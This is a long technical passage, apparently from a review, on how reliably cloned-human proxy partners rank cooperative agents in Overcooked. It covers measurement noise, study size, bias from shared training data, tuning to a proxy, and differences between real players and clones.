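Random error in the human scores limits how well any proxy can correlate with them. Even a proxy that exactly predicted each agent's average score across the whole population would have a measured correlation below 1, because the study's human scores come from one sample of people and are partly due to chance.

Charles Spearman, who devised the rank coefficient, also worked out the size of this effect, which statisticians call attenuation. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula in general terms. Applied to proxies, it is

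$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{\text{proxy}}\; r_{\text{human}}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reliability of a set of scores, the correlation between two independent repeats of the same measurement. Games with a proxy cost almost nothing, so a team can run enough of them to bring $r_{\text{proxy}}$ close to 1. The ceiling on a perfect proxy's expected correlation with the human scores is then $\sqrt{r_{\text{human}}}$. That is about 0.95 if scores from two groups of people would correlate at 0.90, and about 0.71 if they would correlate at only 0.50.

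Dividing by the square root reverses the effect and estimates what the correlation would have been without noise:

$$\rho_{\text{true}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{proxy}}\; r_{\text{human}}}}.$$

If the human ranking in ZSC-Eval was as reliable as the two GAMMA tables suggest (0.94), a perfect proxy would correlate with it at 0.97 on average, and correcting for noise raises the actual proxy's 0.60 on Counter Circuit only to 0.62. For noise alone to bring a perfect proxy down to 0.60 on average, rankings from two groups of people would have to correlate at only 0.36. That seems unlikely across all five agents, because self-play usually scores far below the others. It is quite possible among the top three alone, which is where the proxy made all its errors on Counter Circuit.

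The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimate it uses. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a review of research on attractiveness ratings, found an average correlation of 0.70 between static and dynamic ratings. Correcting it with one published reliability estimate gave 0.96, and with another gave 0.83. The review warns against treating either figure as close to the true correlation. Spearman derived the formula for scores, so it is only approximate for ranks. With five or six agents, the reliability estimate is also very rough.

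It also assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains that other kinds of error can push a correlation up instead of down. The way researchers train agents can create such errors.

### Lucky training runs

Two agents trained by the same method from different random starting points, or seeds, can differ in quality. If people and the proxy both play with the same trained copy, an unusually good copy raises both scores, which raises the correlation. That correlation correctly measures how well the proxy ranks those particular copies. It is weaker evidence of how well the proxy ranks the methods, because another training run might have produced a different order with both people and the proxy.

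If people and the proxy play with copies of an agent from different training runs, random differences between the runs add noise and lower the correlation. Wang and colleagues used five seeds for their simulated tests in Overcooked but don't mention seeds when describing their human experiment. Liang and colleagues drew one of five copies at random for each game with people, so they came closer to ranking methods.

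A study can handle this by treating every trained copy as a separate agent and recording which copy each person met. Researchers could then check whether the proxy ranks the methods correctly on average and whether it can pick the best of several copies of one method. A team about to release an agent needs to know both.

### One agent each, or all of them

How researchers assign agents to participants also affects the noise. Each participant in the 2019 study played with one kind of agent, while those in ZSC-Eval played with all seven.

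Rankings are more reliable when the same people play with every agent. Suppose that differences in skill give people's average scores a standard deviation of 40 points, and that each person's score has a standard deviation of 30 points from game to game. Agent A is truly 10 points better than agent B, and each agent plays one game with each of twenty people. If the two agents play with separate groups, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of about 16 points, and B comes out ahead roughly one time in four. If they play with the same twenty people, differences in skill cancel out, the standard error drops to 9.5 points, and B comes out ahead about one time in seven.

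When each person plays with all the agents, the last agent gets a more practised partner, because people improve as they go. Liang and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of games played. About half of their participants (49.5%) called themselves novices at Overcooked, and 17.9% were new to video games. Wang and colleagues gave people an unscored warm-up game and shuffled the order of the agents, which spreads the benefit of practice evenly on average.

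With enough people, shuffling works well. If scores rose by 5 points with each of seven games, chance differences in the order would shift an agent's average by about 2 points in a study of 20 people and by less than 1 point in a study of 145. What shuffling can't fix is that the human ranking then mixes beginners with people who have had several minutes of practice. If beginners do best with one agent and practised players with another, the average hides it, and a proxy could be right about one group and wrong about the other. Researchers can look for this by ranking the agents separately on early and late games. (People also adjust to the particular agent they are playing with, which is a different problem.)

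### What an adequate test would need

The most obvious need is more agents. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for a Spearman coefficient by converting it to $z = \operatorname{artanh}\rho$, adding and subtracting $1.96\sqrt{1.06/(n-3)}$, and converting back. It is crude for five agents, but it shows how slowly the uncertainty shrinks:

| Agents | Interval around 0.60 | Interval around 0.90 |
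|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.63 to 0.97 | 0.05 to 0.99 |
| 10 | −0.07 to 0.90 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.20 to 0.83 | 0.75 to 0.96 |

With five agents, a correlation of 0.60 could come from a proxy that is nearly perfect or from one that tends to rank agents in the opposite order from real people. Twenty agents would at least be enough to distinguish a mediocre proxy from a very good one.

Testing twenty agents is realistic. For their simulated tests, Wang and colleagues trained agents with five methods, using three sizes of partner population for each, plus self-play and E3T, for a total of 17 versions. Versions of one method tend to behave alike, so they provide less evidence than 17 unrelated agents would, but teams use proxies to choose among such similar versions. Paying for playing time isn't a great obstacle either. At the rate Strouse and colleagues paid for twenty short games, it would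 cost a little under $1,100 for 100 people to play once with each of twenty agents in one kitchen.

The agents should also cover the range of quality that the proxy will have to judge. A few weak ones help check whether the proxy detects obvious failures. Most should be good enough that a team would consider releasing them, and the study should report a separate coefficient for that group.

The number of people a study needs depends on the smallest gap that matters. Suppose scores vary by the invented figure of 30 points from game to game, and every person plays with every agent. The study then needs about 35 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of one soup between two agents, and about 140 for a gap of half a soup. ZSC-Eval's 145 people may well have been enough to rank its agents reliably, and its main limitation was having too few agents.

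The published coefficient should come with a confidence interval. Researchers can get one by drawing a new set of participants at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, recalculating the coefficient, and repeating this several thousand times. The interval shows how much the result depends on who played. Drawing the agents at random as well shows how much it also depends on which agents were in the study. This second interval will be much wider when there are few agents, and it is the relevant one for someone who wants to use the proxy on a new agent.

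Agreement on pairs of agents should be counted separately, since most decisions are between two versions. Mathur and colleagues did this for translation, checking whether people also found a significant difference when metric scores differed by various amounts. They looked for two errors, which were accepting a change that people judged worse or no better and rejecting one that people judged a real improvement. They concluded that guarding against the first error would require impractically large improvements, even with leading metrics. With the same count for a proxy, a team could judge whether a 5-point lead in simulation is enough to act on or whether it should wait for 30.

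Finally, a proxy's correlation with human rankings should be compared with the correlation between two human rankings. The simplest way to get the latter is to split the participants at random into two halves, rank the agents by each half's scores, and correlate the rankings. Averaging over many splits keeps the result from depending on any one of them. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast, similarly uses repeated measurements to estimate how much noise has weakened a correlation. Each half's ranking is noisier than the full sample's because it is based on fewer people. If the halves correlate at $r$, the full sample's reliability is about $2r/(1+r)$, so a correlation of 0.80 between halves implies a reliability of about 0.89.

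A fair test then compares how well the proxy and one half of the people each predict the other half's ranking. If the two halves' rankings correlate at 0.95 and the proxy reaches only 0.60, the proxy is at fault. If the halves correlate at only 0.65, the agents are too close to rank reliably with that many people, and a proxy at 0.60 does nearly as well as a second group of players would. Wang and colleagues recorded the score of every game, so they could calculate this baseline for all seven agents without running more games.

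## Does a proxy favour agents trained on similar human data?

Even a study with plenty of agents and participants can produce a misleading ranking if the proxy resembles the partner that one of the agents trained with. The usual case is PPO-BC, which trains with one cloned human. Researchers then score it with a second clone, made by the same method from the other half of the same recordings. This probably inflates PPO-BC's proxy score, but the clearest evidence comes from a single kitchen. In another study that used this kind of proxy, the clone-trained agent still ranked below one trained without human data.

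An error that affects every agent equally does no harm to a ranking. Write the proxy score of agent $A$ as its human score plus an error $b(A)$:

$$S_{\text{proxy}}(A) = S_{\text{human}}(A) + b(A).$$

If $A$ does better than $B$ with people, the proxy reverses them only when

$$b(B) - b(A) > S_{\text{human}}(A) - S_{\text{human}}(B).$$

If most agents score 50 points lower with a proxy than with people, but PPO-BC scores only 20 lower, then PPO-BC will rank above any of those agents with the proxy if they beat it by less than 30 points with people.

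### Two clones from one set of recordings

In the 2019 study, the two clones learned from different games, but they shared the same inputs, network design and rule for getting unstuck, and both imitated workers from the same online marketplace. If any of these gives both clones the same flaw, PPO-BC can learn to exploit it during training and then earn points from it in the test. Carroll and colleagues thought the practice clone was probably closer to the proxy than to a real person.

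One likely shared flaw is standing still. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that 58% of the actions in the human recordings are "do nothing", so the clones stay in one place most of the time. The paper suggests that the game moved too fast for people to react. At 400 timesteps a minute, a player has 0.15 seconds to choose each action. An agent that practises with such a clone can learn to walk round its partner and do most of the cooking. This works well with a proxy that also stands still but may work less well with an active person.

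Some of this stillness does reflect how people play, though. Strouse and colleagues analysed the games that people played with their agents and found that the people rarely moved, so an agent that predicts pauses is partly right about its human partners.

Carroll and colleagues also found that, when people played with agents, both clones predicted the people's moves better than the self-play and PBT agents did. PPO-BC had therefore practised with a more realistic partner, and part of its lead with the proxy carried over to people.

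They also considered that PPO-BC may have led because it practised in a wider range of situations, since a clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent. Its partner's resemblance to people then wouldn't matter. They thought this unlikely because PBT and planning agents should also cope with varied situations and still did badly. Gessler and colleagues later found that Overcooked agents fail mostly because they trained on too few kinds of states, which makes this explanation more plausible. If it is right, less of PPO-BC's lead depends on any similarity between the two clones.

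### Practising with the test partner itself

In the 2019 study, Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with the proxy itself as its practice partner. They used the same training method as for PPO-BC and called this agent's performance the "gold standard". PPO-BC came closer to this standard than self-play and PBT did, and the researchers attributed its remaining gap to differences between the clone it trained with and the proxy.

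That gap shows how much an agent gains by practising with the test partner itself rather than a closely related one. PPO-BC may have an advantage over FCP or MEP from practising with a related partner rather than an unrelated one, but the gap doesn't measure that advantage. The gold-standard agent also never played with people, so its extra points could reflect better cooperation or just familiarity with one clone.

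Even with full access to the proxy, the gold-standard agent earned less with it than self-play agents earned with copies of themselves. The proxy's mistakes limit a team's score. As agents approach that limit, their proxy scores become similar, even if they would perform very differently with people.

Practising with a clone trained on the same recordings as the test proxy isn't always useful. Carroll and colleagues tested two planners with the proxy on the two layouts where planning was feasible. The planner that used the proxy as its model of the partner did well, but the one that used the practice clone often got stuck in loops that lasted until the end of the game. No random move could break a loop because, to keep the computation manageable, every player always took its most probable action. Two such clones can evidently differ enough to make an agent fail if it relies on exact predictions.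 PPO-BC is less fragile because it practises with a clone that acts partly at random.

### PPO-BC with the proxy and with people

Liang and colleagues left agents trained on human data out of their main proxy comparison, but an appendix gives results for PPO-BC and human-adaptive GAMMA with a proxy trained on held-out recordings. Human-adaptive GAMMA is the version adjusted with human data, and it did best with people.

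The team created practice partners for this agent by encoding recorded human games with GAMMA's autoencoder, averaging the encodings, and drawing new partners from near that average. The agent therefore practised with many different partners, most of which played more like humans than GAMMA's usual simulated partners do.

With the held-out proxy, human-adaptive GAMMA learned faster than PPO-BC on Counter Circuit but finished no better. With people, it scored far higher there:

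| Agent | Practice partners | Human score, Counter Circuit | Human score, Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | Simulated population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| MEP | Simulated population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| PPO-BC | One cloned human | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| PPO-BC with GAMMA | Varied partners learned from human data | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Human-adaptive GAMMA | Varied partners learned from simulated and human data | 91.1 | 93.1 |

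The 37.6-point difference in human scores on Counter Circuit is nearly two soups per game and is statistically significant (p < 0.001). A team that relied on the proxy would have had no reason to prefer the better agent. On Multi-strategy Counter, the human scores differ by only 7.8 points, which could be chance (p = 0.426), so the lack of a clear winner with the proxy may have been accurate.

Liang and colleagues attribute the Counter Circuit result to PPO-BC learning to exploit a cloned partner and adapting less well to the variety of real people. Another possible explanation is that a weak proxy limits how much a team can score. If both agents were close to that limit, they would have scored about the same even if the proxy gave PPO-BC no special advantage.

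Comparing PPO-BC with plain MEP would help to separate these explanations. MEP used no human data and beat PPO-BC by 22.7 points with people on Counter Circuit. A score limit could hide MEP's lead but couldn't reverse it, so it wouldn't explain a clear win for PPO-BC with the proxy. Liang and colleagues chart the two agents' proxy results separately and don't compare them.

Human-adaptive GAMMA did better than PPO-BC when paired with held-out self-play partners. This agrees with the human result on Counter Circuit, but the test has the opposite bias. It favours human-adaptive GAMMA, whose practice partners came partly from a simulated population and so were more like the held-out partners than PPO-BC's were.

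Both agents learned from human recordings, so human data alone can't explain why one did so much better with people. A more likely reason is that PPO-BC practised with a single clone. But more varied partners modelled on a small set of human recordings didn't help much. Replacing the clone with a GAMMA model trained only on human data raised PPO-BC's score by about 6 points on Counter Circuit (p = 0.01). On Multi-strategy Counter, the score fell by about 8 points, though the drop wasn't significant (p = 0.07).

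### When an agent without human data wins

Training with a partner similar to the proxy does not always put an agent first. In Strouse and colleagues' tests, FCP used no human data, yet with the proxy it scored higher on every layout than BCP, their version of PPO-BC, which had trained with a model closely related to the proxy.

The 114 participants delivered significantly more soups when paired with FCP than with BCP, and more with BCP than with a self-play agent (p < 0.001 for both). The proxy had ranked the three agents in the same order, so any unfair advantage BCP had was too small to change the ranking.

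FCP probably did well with both the proxy and people because it had practised with untrained and half-trained agents, and so had learned to work with a partner that contributes little. When Strouse and colleagues kept only the fully trained partners, FCP's score with the proxy fell from 10.6 soups to 4.7, and its score with people also fell significantly.

In the GAMMA study, PPO-BC scored higher than FCP when paired with people on both layouts, by 27 points on Counter Circuit and 51 on Multi-strategy Counter. Liang and colleagues report no significance test for this pair, but both gaps are more than fifteen times their standard error. The complexity of Multi-strategy Counter can't fully explain why these results differ from those of Strouse and colleagues, who also used Counter Circuit and found that FCP did at least as well there as every other agent.

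The two teams trained their agents differently:

- **FCP's partners.** Liang and colleagues used a smaller population, of eight self-play agents instead of 32. In the earlier team's own proxy tests, a cut of that size lowered the score from 10.6 soups to 9.1. A drop of that size would explain only a small part of the reversal.
- **The amount of human data.** Strouse and colleagues recorded 6,000 timesteps of joint play per layout. Liang and colleagues had about 18,000 for Counter Circuit and 15,000 for Multi-strategy Counter, so their clone had two and a half to three times as much to learn from.
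- **Practice time.** Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion timesteps across all five kitchens. Liang and colleagues gave agents with simulated partners 100 million timesteps and agents with human data 150 million, which may have favoured PPO-BC.

The choice of ingredients also makes Multi-strategy Counter difficult for FCP. Yu and colleagues trained FCP on another layout with both ingredients and found that every partner in its population had settled on onion soup. The resulting agent ignored a person making tomato soup and spoiled the soup by adding onions. If the same thing happened on Multi-strategy Counter, even a rough clone of people who used tomatoes would have been a better practice partner than FCP's whole population.

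A clone can therefore be the better practice partner in a kitchen where people do things that simulated partners never learn. PPO-BC could deserve a high proxy score there, and disregarding that score because of the shared data would also be a mistake. In a kitchen with one recipe, a large population of simulated partners may already cover most of what people do, so a clone made from a few games would add less.

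### Tuning by proxy score

Researchers can fit an agent to a proxy without training it on any human data. They may try several designs, keep the one that scores best with the proxy, and report that score as a test result. Using proxy scores to choose when to stop training, or which saved version to keep, has the same effect.

Strouse and colleagues disclose that they used held-out partners, including the human proxy, to help choose their model. They chose FCP's population size based on scores with this proxy, and used the same proxy to compare FCP with BCP. The proxy comparison, which FCP won, is therefore not quite an independent test, but the human study is.

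One danger in such a choice is that, among several equally good designs, the one with the highest score has probably been lucky, so its score overstates its quality. Each of the six population sizes had a standard error of about 0.2 soups. If all six had been equally good, the highest score would have been about 0.3 soups too high on average. The observed difference between the smallest population and the one the team chose was much larger, at 2.2 soups. The team also didn't choose the population size with the highest score, which was 128, at 10.8 soups.

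A design choice can also improve an agent's results with the proxy but not with people. More games with the same proxy won't reveal this, because the improvement in the proxy score is real and repeatable. Strouse and colleagues also tested one of their design choices with people. They included partners from earlier stages of training, which helped with both the proxy and people.

In the 2019 study, Carroll and colleagues do not state which partner's scores guided the changes they made to their training settings after the user study. If they used the proxy's scores, the final simulated results come from agents partly tuned to the proxy used to test them.

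None of these studies measured how much tuning inflated a proxy score. A team could measure this without recruiting anyone to play with its agents, by making two proxies from different recordings, choosing a design with one, and scoring every candidate with both. If the chosen design's lead over the others is smaller with the second proxy, the drop estimates the inflation.

### One public proxy for a whole field

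A team that never tunes its agents to a proxy can still benefit from tuning by others. If many groups test new methods with the same public proxy, publish those that score well, and build on one another's work, the field may over several years select for methods that suit that proxy, even if no group does anything wrong.

Overcooked research has the conditions for this kind of bias. Wang and colleagues list nine earlier Overcooked projects that used human proxies, though not all used the same one. They describe the kind of proxy introduced in 2019 as the most widely used test partner. *PECAN* (2023) tested its method with a cloned human and then with people, on the same five layouts. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* published its clones so that others could reproduce its results. Shared clones make scores from different papers easier to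 compare, but they also lead different projects to aim for high scores with the same clones.

These studies show reuse, but none tested whether it has inflated scores. The ranking in ZSC-Eval gives only weak evidence against a general advantage for methods developed using human proxies. On Counter Circuit, the proxy ranked MEP too high and HSP too low, even though both methods' developers had tested them with human proxies. If years of reuse had favoured such methods in general, both should have benefited.

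A direct test would score methods from different years with both the old public proxy and a new one made from fresh recordings. If the newer methods do worse relative to the older ones with the new proxy, reusing the old proxy has probably distorted the rankings. The new recordings should come from the same kind of players under the same conditions. Otherwise, a change in the players could produce the same result.

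### What the defences remove

Researchers have three main defences against these problems:

| Defence | Training on similar data | Tuning by proxy score | Reuse across a field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the proxy from held-out recordings | Partly removes | Doesn't remove | Doesn't remove |
| Keep the proxy hidden | Doesn't remove | Reduces | Reduces |
| Compare only agents that saw no human data | Removes | Doesn't remove | Doesn't remove |

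Held-out recordings prevent an agent from fitting itself to the exact games behind the proxy. However, the two clones still share similarities that come from how researchers recruited the players, ran the game and built the models. A stricter version would record the test games with different people at a slower speed and use another kind of network for the proxy, so that PPO-BC would have fewer shared flaws to exploit.

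Organisers can keep a proxy hidden on a server and score the agents that researchers submit, as they do for the card game Hanabi. Researchers can't train on the proxy itself, but they can still train on a clone of similar people. Each score also gives them a little information about the proxy, so organisers need to limit the number of submissions, because hiding the proxy does little to prevent tuning if researchers can get unlimited scores.

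The most effective way to keep a proxy from favouring agents trained on similar data is to compare only agents that saw no human data, as Liang and colleagues did in their main proxy results. But researchers then can't use the proxy to test whether human data helps, which is one of the questions they most want to answer. Excluding agents trained on human data also doesn't make the remaining rankings reliable. None of the five methods in the ZSC-Eval comparison trained on human recordings, yet the proxy reversed the human order of the best three on Counter Circuit, an error that similarity between training and test data can't explain.

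Researchers who want to keep PPO-BC in the comparison could measure the favouritism directly. They would record two separate groups of players and make a practice clone and a test proxy from each. Agent $A_1$ would practise with the clone of group 1 and agent $A_2$ with the clone of group 2, and both would then play with both proxies, $P_1$ and $P_2$. The average advantage of a match between training and test data is

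$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(A_1,P_1) - J(A_2,P_1) + J(A_2,P_2) - J(A_1,P_2)\big].$$

Suppose $A_1$ scores 150 with $P_1$ and 130 with $P_2$, while $A_2$ scores 120 and 140. Then $F = \tfrac{1}{2}(30 + 10) = 20$, so a match raises scores by an average of 20 points, or one soup, per game. If one agent is generally better, both of its scores rise equally, and if one proxy is easier, both agents' scores with it rise equally, so neither affects $F$. But if both groups come from the same website and play at the same speed, $F$ won't include any advantage that comes from flaws the two groups share.

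## Why do people respond to an agent differently from a proxy?

A proxy can misrank agents even when none of them trained on human data, because people don't play like the proxy. They learn an agent's habits, differ from one another, cope with situations the proxy has never encountered, and play at their own skill level and speed. These differences change a ranking only if they affect some agents more than others.

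Whatever the cause, a proxy reverses the order of two agents only if it overrates the weaker one, relative to the stronger, by more than the true gap between them. In a longer ranking, the whole order is sure to hold if the largest and smallest errors (proxy score minus score with real people) differ by less than the smallest true gap between neighbouring agents.

A proxy's errors can also differ between agents without changing the ranking. A proxy that halves every score would give 100, 80 and 50 points to agents that score 200, 160 and 100 with real people. It underestimates the best agent by 100 points and the worst by only 50, but the order stays the same because the difference in error between any two agents is only half the gap between their real scores.

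### People learn an agent's habits

People change how they play once they know what to expect from a partner. In the 2019 study, the self-play and PBT agents in Cramped Room always delivered soup by the same route, even with a person standing in the way. Carroll and colleagues noted that people could learn the route and stay out of the way. On Coordination Ring, these agents usually tried to go round in one direction for a given job, and kept colliding with a person until the person gave way. The proxy has no memory, so it can't learn from the collisions.

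Carroll and colleagues guessed that PPO-BC had a smaller lead with people than with the proxy because people learn an agent's habits, which helps rigid agents most. People have less need to adjust to PPO-BC because it already suits roughly how they play. If the guess is right, tests with the proxy underrate self-play and PBT agents, and the gaps between agents shrink when people play.

An agent can overtake another if people learn to work around its weaknesses and the proxy doesn't. Suppose a flexible agent scores 80 points with a proxy, a middling one 60 and a rigid one 40. People learn to work around the rigid agent, and the scores with them are 85, 60 and 65. The proxy score was 25 points too low for the rigid agent and exactly right for the middling one. That difference in error is larger than the 5-point gap between their human scores, so the two agents change places. The flexible agent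 still comes first, so a team that wanted only the winner would have chosen correctly.

The 2019 study doesn't show how much of the narrowing came from adaptation, because the researchers also changed the agents' training settings between the two tests. Scores rose over the session in the GAMMA study, but Liang and colleagues changed the agent from round to round, so the rise mainly reflects people getting better at the game and at playing with agents in general. If that practice adds the same number of points with every agent, it doesn't change the ranking.

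People can also narrow the gaps without learning anything about a particular agent. Liang and colleagues point out that a person with a poor partner can do the work alone. This isn't possible in Forced Coordination, where a person can learn to adapt to a poor agent but can't do its share of the work. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* notes that the weaker player limits the team's score there.

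The human study of HSP gave people plenty of time to adapt. Yu and colleagues assigned 12 volunteers to each of five layouts and let them try four agents for as long as they liked. The volunteers then played 24 games for the highest score they could get, six with each agent. The researchers also tested the same methods with the cloned humans from 2019. These are the average scores on Counter Circuit, with the agent in the first of the two starting positions:

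| Partner | HSP | MEP | FCP | TrajDiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned human | 107.4 | 108.8 | 95.9 | 60.1 |
| People | 158.0 | 136.9 | 127.7 | 112.6 |

The agents acted more slowly in the games with people, so totals aren't directly comparable between rows, but the gaps within each row are informative. TrajDiv trailed MEP by 49 points with the clone and by only 24 with people, as one would expect if people make up for a weak partner.

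Something other than people compensating for poor partners must have helped HSP. It was level with MEP when paired with the clone, so it had no special weakness for people to make up for, yet it finished 21 points ahead of MEP with people. The ZSC-Eval proxy also underrated HSP relative to MEP on this layout.

Adaptation may also favour flexible agents. If people change their approach during a game, an agent that notices the change has an advantage that it can't show with an unchanging proxy. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested this ability using simulated partners. Its agent, TALENTS, sorts partners into $K$ styles and gives each style a weight, which rises when that style predicts the partner's actions well. After each update, the agent redistributes a small share $\alpha$ of the total weight equally among the styles:

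$$w_c = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Here $\tilde w_c$ is the weight of style $c$ before sharing and $w_c$ is its weight afterwards. Because no weight can fall below $\alpha/K$, the agent can quickly return to a style it had almost ruled out.

Halfway through a game, the researchers replaced the partner with one that had different preferences. A version of TALENTS without the sharing step couldn't update its belief and earned less in the second half. The sharing step would help little with a partner that never changes, so the two versions might rank equally when tested with such a proxy. People's adaptation can therefore help both rigid agents, which people adjust to, and agents that track a changing partner. Which effect is larger depends on the agents being compared.

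### One clone for many kinds of player

The 2019 proxy is a single model per layout, trained on the play of many people. If half of them go left in some situation and half go up, a well-fitted proxy gives each move a probability of one half. It may then switch between the two moves from one timestep to the next, even though each person it copies had a consistent plan.

Zhang and colleagues found a split like this among the simulated agents that CECP trains with. When an agent on Counter Circuit stood below the right-hand pot, holding an onion and facing left, some agents preferred to move left and others to turn to the pot. Averaging the two habits would produce a partner that wavers between them. The 2019 clones can partly avoid this because their inputs include the direction they are facing, so they can learn to keep walking the same way. But they have no memory of which plan they were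 following.

Two comparisons suggest that clones leave out much of human play. For three layouts, Yu and colleagues measured each player's share of the onions the team put in pots during a game and share of the team's deliveries. Someone who did all the cooking and none of the serving would have shares of 1 and 0. The clones' shares covered only a narrow part of the range found in recorded human play.

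Liang and colleagues mapped games differently, by running each one through GAMMA's encoder and reducing the resulting numbers to two dimensions. The human proxy's games again covered only part of the area covered by human games. Reducing the numbers to two dimensions can distort distances, so this map is weaker evidence than the simple shares of onions and deliveries. Both teams were also promoting methods that add variety to an agent's training partners.

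These comparisons measure missing variety, but not its effect on rankings. That effect depends on how the agents do with the missing kinds of player. Suppose agent A scores 100 points with one kind of player and 20 with another, while agent B scores 70 with both. A proxy that imitates only the first kind ranks A above B. If a share $p$ of the public plays in the first way, A's human score is

$$100p + 20(1-p) = 20 + 80p,$$

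which exceeds 70 only if $p$ is more than 0.625. If the public is evenly divided, A averages 60 and the proxy has the order wrong. The proxy would be right about a public in which 70% of people play in the first way, even though it omits the other 30%.

A proxy that lacks the variety of real players tends to overrate specialized agents that happen to suit it and underrate agents that do reasonably well with everyone. The missing players don't distort the ranking if they affect all the agents alike or are rare enough.

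The HSP study gives a real example in Distant Tomato, a layout where cooks can make onion or tomato soup but tomatoes take more walking. A mixed soup earns nothing. With people who preferred onions, four methods scored almost the same, from 325 points for MEP to 344 for FCP. Yu and colleagues also wrote a simple program that only puts tomatoes in pots. With this partner, HSP averaged 278 points and the others between 16 and 23. A test with only people who preferred onions would have missed this difference.

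HSP scored 3 points less than FCP with the onion cooks and 262 points more with the tomato program. If everyone played like one of these two partners, HSP would have the higher average once a little over 1% played like the tomato program. But real people were less rigid than the program. When Yu and colleagues asked their volunteers to score as highly as possible, FCP averaged 351 points from the first starting position and HSP averaged 332. Scores varied so much between games that this gap could easily be chance.

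A likely reason is that people who would rather cook tomatoes can switch to onions when they want points. Yu and colleagues raise this possibility, which is why they also recorded what the agents did. HSP correctly added 1.41 tomatoes per game to pots that already held some, and the other methods never did. People's willingness to adapt can hide a difference between agents that a more varied set of proxies would expose. That difference matters if users will have to give up their own way of playing to score well.

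A similar test helps to explain HSP's result on Counter Circuit. Another of the programs keeps putting onions on the middle counter, where the agent can pick them up and carry them to a pot. With the agent in the first starting position, HSP averaged 149 points with this program, MEP 112 and TrajDiv 110. HSP led MEP by 37 points with this program and by 21 with people, but had no lead with the clone. Yu and colleagues also counted the onions passed over the counter in the human games, and HSP's teams passed the most.

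TrajDiv may also have recovered with people because it needed a partner who passed onions more than one who adapted to it. In the same figures, it scored only 60 with the clone but 110 with the onion-passing program, which never learns. The program isn't a good substitute for people in every respect, though. From the second starting position, FCP averaged only 72 points with the program, well below TrajDiv's 108, but beat TrajDiv with people (118 to 105).

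This is good evidence that an agent's ability to receive and pass onions affects its rank with people. It doesn't yet show that this ability makes less difference with the clone. If the clone rarely passes onions, HSP has few chances to benefit from the ability and should tie with MEP. Counting the clone's own passes would show whether they are that rare.

### Situations the proxy has never met

Carroll and colleagues trained the proxy on games between people, then paired it with artificial agents. An agent may stand where no person stood, leave a dish in an odd place or refuse to give way. The proxy has no similar examples to copy, so its predictions may be poor. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of difference between the data a model was trained on and the situations it is used in.

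An unusual agent exposes the proxy to this problem more often. Suppose one agent leads the proxy into an unfamiliar situation on 0.1% of timesteps and another on 1%. If a game lasts 400 timesteps, the proxy avoids all such situations in 67% of games with the first agent but only 2% with the second. A mistake can also lead to further unfamiliar situations, so the second agent may lose far more than ten times as many points. A person who had never seen the agent before could usually think of something sensible to do in these situations.

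The proxy should therefore underrate agents that play well in ways people don't, and favour agents that stick to patterns common in human games. This would add to any advantage PPO-BC gets from training with a related clone.

In the 2019 study, the clones at least predicted people's moves better than self-play and PBT agents did. To keep the calculation from breaking down, Carroll and colleagues assumed that every model gave a probability of at least 0.1% to whatever the person did. This minimum limited the penalty for confident mistakes, which self-play and PBT agents made most often, so the clones' advantage would have been larger without it.

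But a clone that predicts people better than a self-play agent does may still be a poor substitute for them. Carroll and colleagues write that the model they trained with had "much poorer predictive power" for real people than for the proxy. They averaged the prediction results over games with all three kinds of agent. Prediction error distorts a ranking only if it is larger with one agent than with another, and the average can't show whether it is. Separate figures for self-play, PBT and PPO-BC would test this directly, using games that already exist.

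Predicting single moves is also easier than playing a whole game. Since people did nothing on more than half of the recorded timesteps, a model can be right much of the time by predicting that a player will stand still. If the model takes that player's place, it may stand still for too long. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to doing nothing. If it has no memory of how long it has waited and nothing else changes, that probability stays the same, and the model takes an average of 20 timesteps to act.

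The rule that forces a random action after three timesteps in one place limits such stalls, but it makes the proxy less human in another way. A person may sensibly stand beside the pot with a dish until the soup is ready. Taken literally, the rule would make a waiting proxy move around or leave. Carroll and colleagues saw no significant side effects, but they don't report testing whether the rule changes the agents' ranking.

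How much a stalled proxy lowers each agent's score depends on the kitchen. On Counter Circuit, an agent that finds a way past a motionless partner can still score by cooking alone, while one that waits for onions to be passed over the counter can't. The first agent then ranks higher with the proxy, although the second might do better with people. In Forced Coordination, a stalled proxy stops every agent, so all the scores move towards zero and small differences or luck can decide the order.

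Carroll and colleagues attributed PPO-BC's poorer results with people in these two kitchens to weak clones, but they didn't test the same agents with better and worse clones to see whether the ranking changed.

Sometimes the agent causes the stall. In OvercookedV2, a version of the game with more complicated recipes, Gessler and colleagues saw self-play agents stop completely or keep delivering the wrong soup when they met a new partner. These agents had developed private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, that the new partner didn't know. People wouldn't know the signals either, so a low proxy score for such an agent may correctly predict that it will do badly with them too.

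People can also put agents in unfamiliar situations. Participants in the GAMMA study complained that some baseline agents moved onions around for no reason or skipped cooking steps. Liang and colleagues suggest that these participants were doing things the agents had never seen in training. If so, testing with a proxy that has a narrow range of behaviour would overrate fragile agents, because the proxy would put them in fewer unfamiliar situations than people do. This explanation is plausible, but the complaints alone can't confirm it.

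### Skill

Carroll and colleagues left the weakest pairs of players out of the 2019 recordings. On Counter Circuit, they dropped games that earned fewer than 180 points, or nine soups, in about 1,200 timesteps. Later studies tested agents with many beginners. In the HSP study, for example, more than 90% of the volunteers had never played Overcooked.

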